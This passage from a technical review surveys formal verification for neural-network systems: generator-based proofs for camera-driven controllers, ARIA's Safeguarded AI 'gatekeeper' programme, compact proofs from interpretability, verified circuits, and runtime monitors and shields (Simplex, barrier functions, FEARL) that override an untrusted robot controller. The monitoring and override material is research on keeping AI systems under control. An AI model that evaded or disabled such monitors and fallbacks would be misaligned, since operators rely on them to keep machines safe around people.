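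Zheng and colleagues recommend dividing the robot's control system into two parts. A network turns the camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, and conventional software plans from the list. "Grasp only an object listed as saline" then has an exact meaning, and a verifier could prove that the planner obeys it. The network that produces the list remains unproved. Zheng and colleagues accept that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open-ended surroundings, and they want the network to report "unknown" when its confidence is low. The remaining problem is whether the list is right, which engineers can test. But the robot has to be designed differently, since a VLA like π0.7 produces movements without any such list.

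### Why local robustness is not enough

Verification research on image networks mostly avoids the problem by proving local robustness, which doesn't require a definition of saline because each photo already has a label. Kaulen and colleagues describe a typical contest problem as one classifier, one image and one limit ε on the change to each pixel, and a set of such problems might use 100 images.

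This is worth proving because it rules out attacks that change an image too slightly for a person to notice, but it covers very few of the images a robot will receive. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.03. If a white bag has the value 0.9 and the shelf behind it 0.2, shifting the camera by the width of one pixel changes the values along the bag's edge by 0.7, more than 20 times ε. Even with proofs for one hundred photos, almost every new photo would fall outside the range they cover. Engineers can add any change that they can write as a formula, such as a 5% rise in brightness, but no formula describes all the ways another photo of the same bag could differ.

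A robust answer can also be wrong. A network that labels every image "saline" is perfectly robust. So is a network that identifies a bag by the hook it hangs on, at least on photos of the usual arrangement, because changing each pixel by 0.03 cannot move a bag to another hook.

Robustness can conflict with the intended property. Suppose saline and potassium chloride come in identical bags, and the camera is so far away that photos of the two differ by at most 0.02 in any pixel. A proof that the network is robust to changes of that size around the saline photo also covers the potassium chloride photo, so it proves that the network calls potassium chloride saline. How much change a network should ignore depends on what is in the picture, so choosing ε again requires deciding what the picture means.

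### A generator in the camera's place

Local robustness also concerns only a single image, while a collision results from a sequence of commands. With a camera in the loop, each step has the form

s′ = f(s, C(P(s))),

where s is the physical state (positions and speeds), P is the camera, C is the controller, f is the physics and s′ is the next state. Engineers know C exactly, because they have the weights, and for simple machines they have good equations for f. Nobody has an equation for P, which depends on paint, dirt, shadows and the time of day. Researchers therefore train another network, a generator g, to draw the image that the camera would produce in state s, and put it in the camera's place.

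Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in a 2022 paper, *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their generator produced an image of the runway using the aircraft's distance to the centreline, its heading, and some random numbers for other variation between images. They joined the generator to the controller to form a single network that took these few inputs instead of all the pixels, which existing verifiers could handle. They proved that, for the images the generator could produce, the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and steer it towards the centre.

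A much simpler version shows how such a proof works. Let p be the aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the centreline. The generator draws the line at column 100 − 5p of the image, shifted by some e between −5 and 5. The controller finds the line at column c and moves the aircraft (c − 100)/10 metres to the right, so that

p′ = p + (−5p + e)/10 = 0.5p + 0.1e.

The new distance is therefore at most half the old one plus half a metre. An aircraft that starts within 4 metres of the centre is within 2.5 metres after one step and 1.75 after two, and the bound approaches 1 metre. This holds for every starting point in the range and every allowed shift.

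On a wet evening, the real controller might mistake a reflection 50 columns to the right for the line. Then p′ = 0.5p + 5, and if the reflection persists, the aircraft drifts towards a point 10 metres off centre. The theorem is still true, but it applies to a generator that never produces reflections. Katz and colleagues knew about this limit and measured how much of the variety in the simulator's images their generator could reproduce.

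### What a deterministic generator proves

The generator's random numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range a proof should allow for them, and a wide range produces an enormous set of images. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers, so the generator always produces the same image for the same state. The generator was trained on 10,000 pairs of states and images, with one loss for differences in the pixels and another for differences in the controller's command. The second loss makes sense because an image error is harmless if it doesn't change the command.

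They tested it on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pendulum upright. Each image has 9,216 pixels, but the generator computes all of them from two numbers, so the verifier has only two inputs. They divided the starting states into 3,600 to 6,400 small cells and computed where the system could be 20 steps after starting in each cell. This took 1.5 to 3.5 hours per task on 64 processor cores, for controllers with only four layers.

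To connect the result to the original camera, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions. From each random starting state, they ran the system once with the camera and once with the generator, and recorded the largest gap between the two paths. With 99 pairs of runs, for example, the gap in a new pair is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the gaps, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded gap. They widened the final reachable set by that amount and checked whether it still lay inside the goal.

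| Task | Gap, generator with random inputs | Gap, deterministic generator | Good cells proved, no widening | Good cells proved, with widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Pole on cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

"Good" cells are those from which all 100 sampled runs with the camera succeeded. The result for the pole shows how much a small modelling error can matter. The pole may lean by at most 12 degrees, and a gap of 0.093 radians is 5.3 degrees, so the proof has to show that the pole stays within 6.7 degrees in the model that uses the generator. Some runs start at 6.9 degrees, which is already outside that limit.

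A later version of the work adds a braking task and a faster way to compute bounds. It leaves 1% of the starting states unsettled for the car but 56% for the brakes, where the proof must also cover quantities the camera cannot measure, such as how strongly the brakes respond. On average, bounding the generator and controller causes between 67% and 78% of the excess width of the reachable sets, and the equations of motion cause the rest. This version also drops the statistical step. Geng and colleagues write that its certificates hold only for the loop with the generator, and leave extending them to the real system for future work.

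They prove that the system made of f, C and g reaches the goal from every state in a proved cell. The same conclusion holds for the real system if f describes the physics correctly and, in every state that arises, the real image leads the controller to a command that the proof allows for. Nobody can prove the condition about images without a formula for the camera, so engineers have to test it on samples.

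The conformal version replaces that condition with a weaker conclusion, a 95% chance of success from a random starting state. Its runs with the camera could support a similar claim without a proof. If 59 random runs all succeed, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. The proof also shows which starting states are safe in the model and covers all the states between the sampled ones, but it does not make the claim about the real camera any stronger than sampling allows.

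These "real" images also came from a simulator, in which the physical state determines every pixel. But in the hospital's store room, the image also depends on the lighting, the stock and who is standing there. A deterministic generator would have to take all of these as inputs, which would bring back the large input space it was meant to avoid. Geng and colleagues expect difficulty with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting, both of which occur in a store room.

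### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning from balancing poles to powerful AI systems in general. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the model's terms;
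- a verifier, which produces a proof, checkable by others, that the system meets the specification in that model.

They rank the options for each part. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators and expert-audited models, to models proved consistent with the basic laws of physics. The strongest guarantees hold in every possible world. LIMIT's guarantee is a small example, since it holds whatever is happening outside the aircraft. The hospital's two requirements cannot be guaranteed this way, because both are about what is outside the robot.

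The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets a powerful AI system act only through solutions that come with a proof, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials.

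The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The money went into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann then took over as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems will not go ahead. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

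Ammann gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026: timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan still lists robots near people and medical devices as possible later applications, but the programme ends in late 2027.

These reasons do not include a finding that the physical world is too hard to model, so the change does not support the critics. But the programme will probably now produce less evidence against them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, software that controls which network traffic may pass. Published standards define exactly the formats of the data a firewall receives, so its specification and environment are far easier to write down than those of a store room.

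### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The case for guaranteed safe AI holds only if people can write an adequate world model and define harm within it, someone will notice if reality departs from the model, and a verifier can find the proofs.

Critics mostly object to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with complete rules, a prover would need far better data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that proposals relying on a formal model of biology would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", when researchers do not even know what much of human RNA does.

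Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model only needs to cover what matters for one property in one setting, and can leave much unspecified. To prove that a robot arm is never moving when it touches a person, engineers can model the person as something that moves in any direction at up to, say, 3 metres per second, without modelling the person's psychology. The starting conditions can also be a range, as in the cells that Geng and colleagues used. Ammann's plan includes a formal language for cases in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities.

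This reply works well for some properties and badly for others. The more a model leaves open, the more likely it is to be true, but the less anyone can prove from it. An arm can stay safe around a person who might move anywhere, at the price of stopping often. No robot can be proved to bring saline in a model where any bag might contain anything. That proof needs definite assumptions about how the pharmacy labels bags and where staff put them, and these are claims about an organisation. Dickson's objection is therefore weak against a proof about collisions and strong against a proof about medicines. (The pole on the cart is a warning even for simple physics, since small errors grew until the proof covered only 13% of the good cells.)

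Harm is also hard to define. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. That is sensible for the hospital, because a patient who gets no saline may also come to harm. But the limit has to cover the whole period of use. If each run of the VLA has an independent chance q of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. At three runs per second, a one-in-a-million risk per run leaves only a 77% chance of no harm in a day. Someone also has to decide what risk is acceptable, and in Ammann's plan, how affected people should agree on this is an open research question.

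Proponents want the system to detect errors in the model during operation. Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model and report anomalies. Such monitors would detect a person moving faster than the model allows, though perhaps too late to stop the arm. If a bag of potassium chloride had a saline label, they would miss the error because everything the cameras can see would match the model.

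The claim about proofs now looks the strongest. In a 2024 comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe AI agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because they expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which has since happened. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on making general AI systems safe. He expects systems restricted to verified tools to be uncompetitive.

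Progress on proofs helps less with the world model, because a program can check a proof but not whether a model of a store room is true. Ammann's plan therefore funds tools to help people examine specifications and assumptions. AI can quickly draft a model and suggest cases the model omits, but finding out how a workplace operates still takes observation. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains while building its models. Those models cover the movement of drugs between organisations, but not details such as which hook a nurse hangs a bag on.

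## Using an explanation of a network in a proof

Verifiers work from a network's weights alone, and a large network has too many cases for them to check. A proof that also used an explanation of how the network works might need far fewer cases. For example, once someone notices that Bollig's readable network computes the larger of its two inputs, a line of algebra proves it for every pair of numbers. Several teams have tried to write such proofs for trained networks.

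### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention step, no feed-forward steps and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they are correct on 99.92% of inputs. There are only 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶, too many to run.

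The researchers found that all 151 networks work in much the same way. The attention step gives each number a score, and the number's weight grows exponentially with its score. A number that is larger by 1 has a score 1.236 higher on average, which multiplies its weight by about 3.44. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights.

If the networks did exactly this and nothing else, a very short proof would be enough. At most three of the four numbers are smaller than the largest, and each has at most 1/3.44 of the largest number's weight. Together they have at most 0.87 times its weight, so the networks would always output the largest number. This proof would cover all 17 million inputs without running the networks.

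The real networks also do other things, such as shifting a number's score by 0.31 on average depending on its position in the list. Deleting these shifts leaves the average accuracy at 99.93%, so someone explaining the network could reasonably ignore them. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of shifts unless it rules that combination out. Suppose each score could be off by 0.31 in either direction. Three numbers that are each one below the largest could then together have up to 1.62 times its weight, and the argument fails for such lists. It still works for lists in which no number is exactly one below the largest, because the other numbers then together have at most 0.47 times the largest number's weight. Those lists make up 94% of all inputs, so the proof now guarantees 94% accuracy instead of 100%, although the network is as accurate as before.

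The actual proofs by Gross and colleagues have two parts. A program reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on accuracy, and a written argument proves that the program's bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The team tried 102 strategies, including these:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
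|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Attention takes a weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Attention also depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof checks only lists with at most three different values. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on the relevant simple lists must also be right on mixtures of them. This proof is about four million times shorter than one that runs every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The method would also be practical for longer lists, since going from four numbers to 20 would multiply the work by only about 25. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower.

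### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. The product is very close to a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number, and its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by simplifying each table separately and bounding what was left over, instead of multiplying the tables out. The worst-case error they calculated for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee about accuracy.

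For example, suppose a network adds 100 leftover terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually about 1 in size. A proof that does not check the signs has to allow for a total as large as 10, but the short proof was meant to avoid the work of checking them.

Gross told Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that multiplying out the tables would be feasible even in a large network if nothing else came between them. But with nonlinear steps in the middle, a proof would have to consider every way those steps could interact, which takes about as much work as running every input.

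Some of the noise does nothing, and further training might suppress it. Because of superposition, other noise comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so it can't simply be deleted. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, but proving this for a particular set normally requires comparing every pair. Gross suggested rearranging networks so that their directions follow a system, and had so far met no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. The 2024 paper is less optimistic, speculating that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

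### Grading explanations with proofs

Gross also told Filan that the project began as a way to get proofs and became a way to measure explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise describes compact proofs as a method for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. The method has an advantage over most tests of faithfulness, because a wrong explanation cannot lead to a false theorem. The program measures how far the real network departs from the explanation, so a bad explanation gives only a weak bound or a long proof.

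*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a bound on its accuracy. The networks it studies combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, and there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two teams had explained such networks differently, and the paper describes structure that both had missed. According to this new explanation, an idealised version of the network treats all pairs alike, so the correct answer's score exceeds the next highest by the same amount for every pair. A program can calculate that margin once and then bound how far the real network departs from the ideal. This proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks trained, and guaranteed less for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. However, the proof ran only three times faster than checking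 every pair.

In each of these cases, someone had to study the network and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on many layers of a model at once. Suppose the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer's activations is wrong by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K. The error after that layer is then at most

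Kε + t,

where t is the new mismatch that the layer introduces. If K is 2, and ε and t both start at 0.01, the bound exceeds 20 after ten layers. The method gave no useful bound for the whole of TinyStories-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, though it did give one within a single feed-forward step.

Part of t comes from features that interact at the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, a neuron's strongest feature accounts on average for 30% of its total feature input. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one crosscoder trained this way, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. So explanations can be trained to suit proofs, much as certified training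 makes networks easier to verify.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues instead use verification to prove that a circuit matches its network. They put a copy of the circuit next to the whole network, feed both the same image and treat the pair as one larger network. The verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of a chosen image. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, making each removal permanent only if the verifier can still prove the match.

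They compared these circuits with ones that an otherwise identical search found by testing sample images:

| Task | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
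| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sizes are the average number of neurons for the digits and of image filters for the other tasks. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so sampling often missed just a few components that mattered, though it took less than a second.

As a second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit still gives the right output whatever values the components outside it take across the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the usual method, which somewhat arbitrarily holds those components at zero or at their average values, passed this test.

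The stricter test can also determine which circuit is right. In the XOR network described earlier, five irreducible circuits all gave the right output when the remaining units were set to 0. All five circuits fail if the remaining units may take any combination of the values they can produce. Leaving out any of the units v₁ to v₅ could flip the output, so the smallest circuit that passes contains all five units. These include v₂, whose failure an engineer could not have predicted from v₁ alone. More generally, Hadad and colleagues prove that if a circuit meets both guarantees when the removed components can take any such combination of values, it still meets them after components are added. Their simple search then ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed.

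These are all small image networks of the kind used in verification contests, and the regions cover only slight changes to particular images. A matching circuit can also be wrong in the same way as its network. The method doesn't make verification easier, since the verifier has to analyse the network and the circuit together. The main gain is an explanation that an engineer can rely on within the region.

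*Certified Circuits* gives a guarantee against a different risk, that a circuit changes when researchers choose slightly different examples. It repeats the search for a circuit many times, deleting examples at random each time, and keeps only the components on which the runs nearly always agree. If each run deletes 90% of the examples and the method requires 95% agreement, its decisions would stay the same after any five additions, deletions or replacements of examples. This guarantee is statistical, and it applies to larger models, including the language model GPT-2 Small. But it covers only the stability of the search, so a stable circuit could still fail to match the network on new inputs.

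In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain a network's decisions through pixels instead of circuits. They find the pixels most likely to change the network's classification of a sign from "stop" to "60 kph", then prove that small changes to those pixels cannot do this. A hospital might want such a result for a network that distinguishes saline from potassium chloride, but it would not show how the network tells them apart.

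### Bounding the gap between a model and its replacement

Explanations of large language models often describe a replacement, such as an SAE or transcoder, instead of the model itself. Ladner and Althoff tried to bound the difference between the replacement and the model. They studied nine sets of replacements for five openly available models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

They first measured how stable the list of the 20 strongest features is when a sentence is reworded. A minor change replaces one word with a synonym, a medium change replaces all the main words before the word under study, and a major change has a language model rephrase the sentence. At each layer they recorded the activations for the different wordings, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point where the list changed most. The overlap in the table is the number of features on both lists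 divided by the number on at least one, so an overlap of 0.33 means 10 of the 20 features stayed on the list. The figures are averages over layers.

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
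| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The overlap was lowest in one layer of GPT-2's SAE, where it fell to 0.27 for minor changes and to 0.05 for major ones, which left only about two of the 20 features. These results suggest that a reading of a model's strongest features can depend heavily on wording. However, the boxes also contain points that no sentence produces, so real paraphrases may change fewer features than the table indicates.

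To bound the gap, Ladner and Althoff build a network that subtracts the replacement's output from the output of the step it replaces. A verifier encloses the possible differences in a zonotope and searches for the smallest δ for which it can prove that no number in the difference exceeds δ anywhere in the box. In the earlier zonotope example, replacing ReLU(x) with x/2 + 0.25 would give a δ of 0.25. The replacements have up to 131,072 features, but because they have only one nonlinear layer, the verifier can combine the tables of weights on either side of it without building a set in 131,072 dimensions. Bounding the gap for one layer and one sentence takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The proof assistant Lean checked the steps that Ladner and Althoff added to the verifier's usual method.

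For GPT-2's SAE, the proved gap at layer 1 was usually below 1, but it grew in later layers. A search for bad inputs also found larger real differences there, so loose bounds do not explain all of the growth.

They then retrained the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that included the size of the reachable differences, which reduced the proved bound by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14 per sentence, which should make the SAE easier to read, though it reconstructed ordinary sentences slightly less well. The bound was still large, with a median of about 50 and values above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, while the box around a typical sentence extends only about 0.7 from its centre in any direction.

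The retrained SAE's list of features was not much more stable. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could match its lowest value in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 met this condition. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. But the model's instability probably does not explain the whole result, because the prediction stayed the same for the other 79% and the boxes include activations that may never occur.

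The guarantee holds for one layer at a time. The verifier cannot trace a change of wording through the whole model, so the researchers built each box from recorded activations. They hope to join the layers by proving that everything one layer can output fits inside the next layer's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6, and enlarging them quickly weakens the proof. In a separate test with boxes of equal width, making them five times wider raised the retrained SAE's median bound from about 95 to about 18,000.

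### How much of a proof an explanation supplies

This work mainly addresses one of the four conditions behind the aircraft proofs, the need to analyse a program in parts. A circuit or replacement with a proved error bound resembles LIMIT with its contract, because the rest of a proof could use the bound without examining how the part works. But the parts of a network are harder to join, because the bounds on successive layers widen until they are useless, whereas the limit on LIMIT's output carried over exactly to the next function.

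Explanations might also help engineers trace parts of a network to requirements, because if they knew what a circuit did, they could ask which requirement it served. A compact proof only bounds the harm that unexplained parts can do. That is enough for a theorem, but a reviewer looking for behaviour that nobody asked for would still have to account for those parts.

Writing the specification remains a separate problem. These proofs concern either tasks with exact answers, such as finding the largest number, or agreement between a network and its explanation. An engineer could write the hospital's specification in terms of the network's own features, such as "the gripper never closes on a bag unless the saline feature is active", and a verifier could in principle check it. But if the feature responds to the hook where saline usually hangs instead of the saline itself, the rule could hold for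 every image while the robot brings the wrong bag.

These proofs also lack a model of the environment. Each covers a single run of a network, and none describes how the store room changes when the arm moves.

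## Placing verified software around an unverified network

The proof about LIMIT, the rate limiter for an aircraft's elevator, holds for any command the function receives, including one from a neural network. Engineers can apply the same idea to a whole robot by putting a small amount of verified software between the network and the motors, then proving that the machine stays safe whatever the network does. This approach is called runtime assurance. A trusted monitor and a trusted fallback can override an untrusted controller during operation. Runtime assurance is the main practical answer to the limits on verifying large networks. It can give strong guarantees about how a machine moves, but much weaker ones about whether the machine does the right job.

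### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 article by Lui Sha and mentions later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which does the job well but which nobody has verified (here, the VLA);
- a fallback controller, which only has to keep the machine safe and is simple enough to verify;
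- a monitor, which tracks the state of the machine;
- a switching rule, which decides whose commands reach the motors.

A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, provably keeps the machine safe. In every control cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the untrusted controller's command would lead to. It lets the command through if that state is recoverable and otherwise switches to the fallback immediately.

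The safety proof assumes that the machine is currently in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is recoverable too. If the monitor rejects it, the fallback starts from the current state, which is recoverable, so the machine stays safe. The same argument applies in every later cycle. The proof doesn't depend on the network's output, so it would still hold if the VLA produced random numbers. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The network supplies the capability, but it has authority over the motors only while the monitor accepts its commands.

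### When the hospital robot has to brake

For the hospital's robot, the simplest fallback is to brake. Suppose the robot drives at up to 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 4 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2b) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m,

where v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking rate. The monitor must therefore act before the gap to the nearest obstacle falls below 0.7 metres. If it checks the gap 20 times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the threshold should be 0.8 metres.

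This proof covers every possible output of the VLA, but it makes three assumptions about the world.

**The range sensor is right.** If it reports 0.9 metres when the true gap is 0.6, the monitor will act too late.

**The brakes work as specified.** On a wet floor that halved the braking rate, the robot would need 1.2 metres to stop. If it started to react 0.7 metres from the obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at 1.4 m/s.

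**The obstacle is assumed not to move towards the robot.** A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would cover 0.9 metres in the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop. The threshold would have to rise to 1.6 metres, plus an allowance for the time between checks.

### A proof that failed on the real robot

An experiment in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such assumptions matter. A wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, with a conventional path-following controller as the fallback. The team computed in advance the states from which the fallback could recover. They divided all combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells and bounded the robot's motion from each cell, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of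 the fallback.

They then deliberately reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds at a time. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never left the 1-metre band. With similar faults and the same switching rule, the physical robot strayed by as much as 11.4 metres. The rule checked only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. By the time the monitor detected a problem, the physical robot could no longer recover within the limit.

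Looking further ahead fixed this. With a horizon of 0.75 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.7 metres of the path in every test. But the team found that horizon by experiment, so the safety of the real robot depended on testing as well as the proof. They hope to add the missing physics to the equations and derive the horizon instead.

The method was otherwise practical. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. In one test, the team let a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver steer the robot along an urban route. The fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

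### Shields and control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the network's commands entirely when it intervenes. A shield leaves the network in charge and only rejects or changes individual unsafe actions. For continuous commands such as speeds, engineers often build the shield from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The shield allows only commands that satisfy

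dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, the machine may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of approach shrinks too, and at h = 0 the machine may not go any closer.

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to keep 0.5 metres from a shelf. Then h is the gap minus 0.5, and it falls at the robot's speed v. If α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

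v ≤ 2 × (gap − 0.5).

With a gap of 2 metres, the limit is 3 m/s, so the shield leaves a command of 2 m/s unchanged. At 1 metre it reduces the command to 1 m/s, and at 0.6 metres to 0.2 m/s. Since h never falls faster than 2h per second, it can approach zero but never reach it.

The factor of 2 depends on the brakes. A robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at 2v, which at 2 m/s is 4 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. With a factor of 3, the shield would let the robot go faster for longer and then require it to brake at 6 m/s², so no achievable command would satisfy the condition. Jäger and colleagues list this as a known weakness of such filters, along with rapid switching on and off near the boundary, which wears out motors.

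For a robot arm, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the safe command closest to the one the VLA proposed. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) represent the arm and the obstacle as ellipsoids and base h on the separation between them. They get the obstacle's ellipsoid from a camera that measures colour and depth, using an existing method in which vision-language reasoning helps to identify hazards. The theorem applies only to these ellipsoids, so if the perception software overlooks a glass vial, the filter will not stop the arm from hitting it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter and a planner that share a corrupted camera stream can fail at the same time. The hospital's monitor should therefore have its own range sensor.

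### FEARL

These designs treat the network as a black box and correct it afterwards. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, instead build a small network into the policy and verify that. Their framework, FEARL, has two modules:

1. A large controller, which can be a VLA, reads the camera image and the instruction. It condenses them into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1.
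2. A safety module with two layers of 32 units receives the context vector and the readings of a few safety sensors, such as distances from a lidar (a laser range scanner). It chooses the robot's action.

Each safety property has the form "if the sensor readings lie in region R, the module does not choose an action from this forbidden list", and must hold for every possible context vector. For example, if the lidar's middle rays read 20 centimetres or less, the module must not choose "forward". A verified module would follow this rule even if the controller hallucinated an open corridor.

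The module does not satisfy the rules for every input, so the team used a verifier to map the input regions where it does. While the robot runs, a shield checks the module's actions only outside those regions.

FEARL was tested in three simulated settings: a flat arena called Playground, indoor navigation by a wheeled robot, and outdoor navigation by a four-legged robot that had to stay inside a 16-metre square. The indoor tests covered two controllers, one custom-built and one based on SmolVLA.

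| Setting | Success without shield | Violations without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced | Inputs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 73.1% | 1.3% | 71.3% | 0.12% | 78.9% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 80.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 1.13% | 91.2% |
| Outdoor | 89.6% | 1.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% | 82.7% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any setting. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and the engineers only had to do it once. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the four rows but not for the VLA. There, the shield prevented about three violations per 100 episodes but led to 12 fewer successes. It replaced about one action in 90, but an episode can last 500 steps, so a single episode could include several replacements.

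The guarantee is also weaker than "verified" suggests. The verifier relies on random samples, and the team set it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. That is a share of all possible inputs, while a robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. The paper's bound on the violation rate is

0.5% × D × (certified share),

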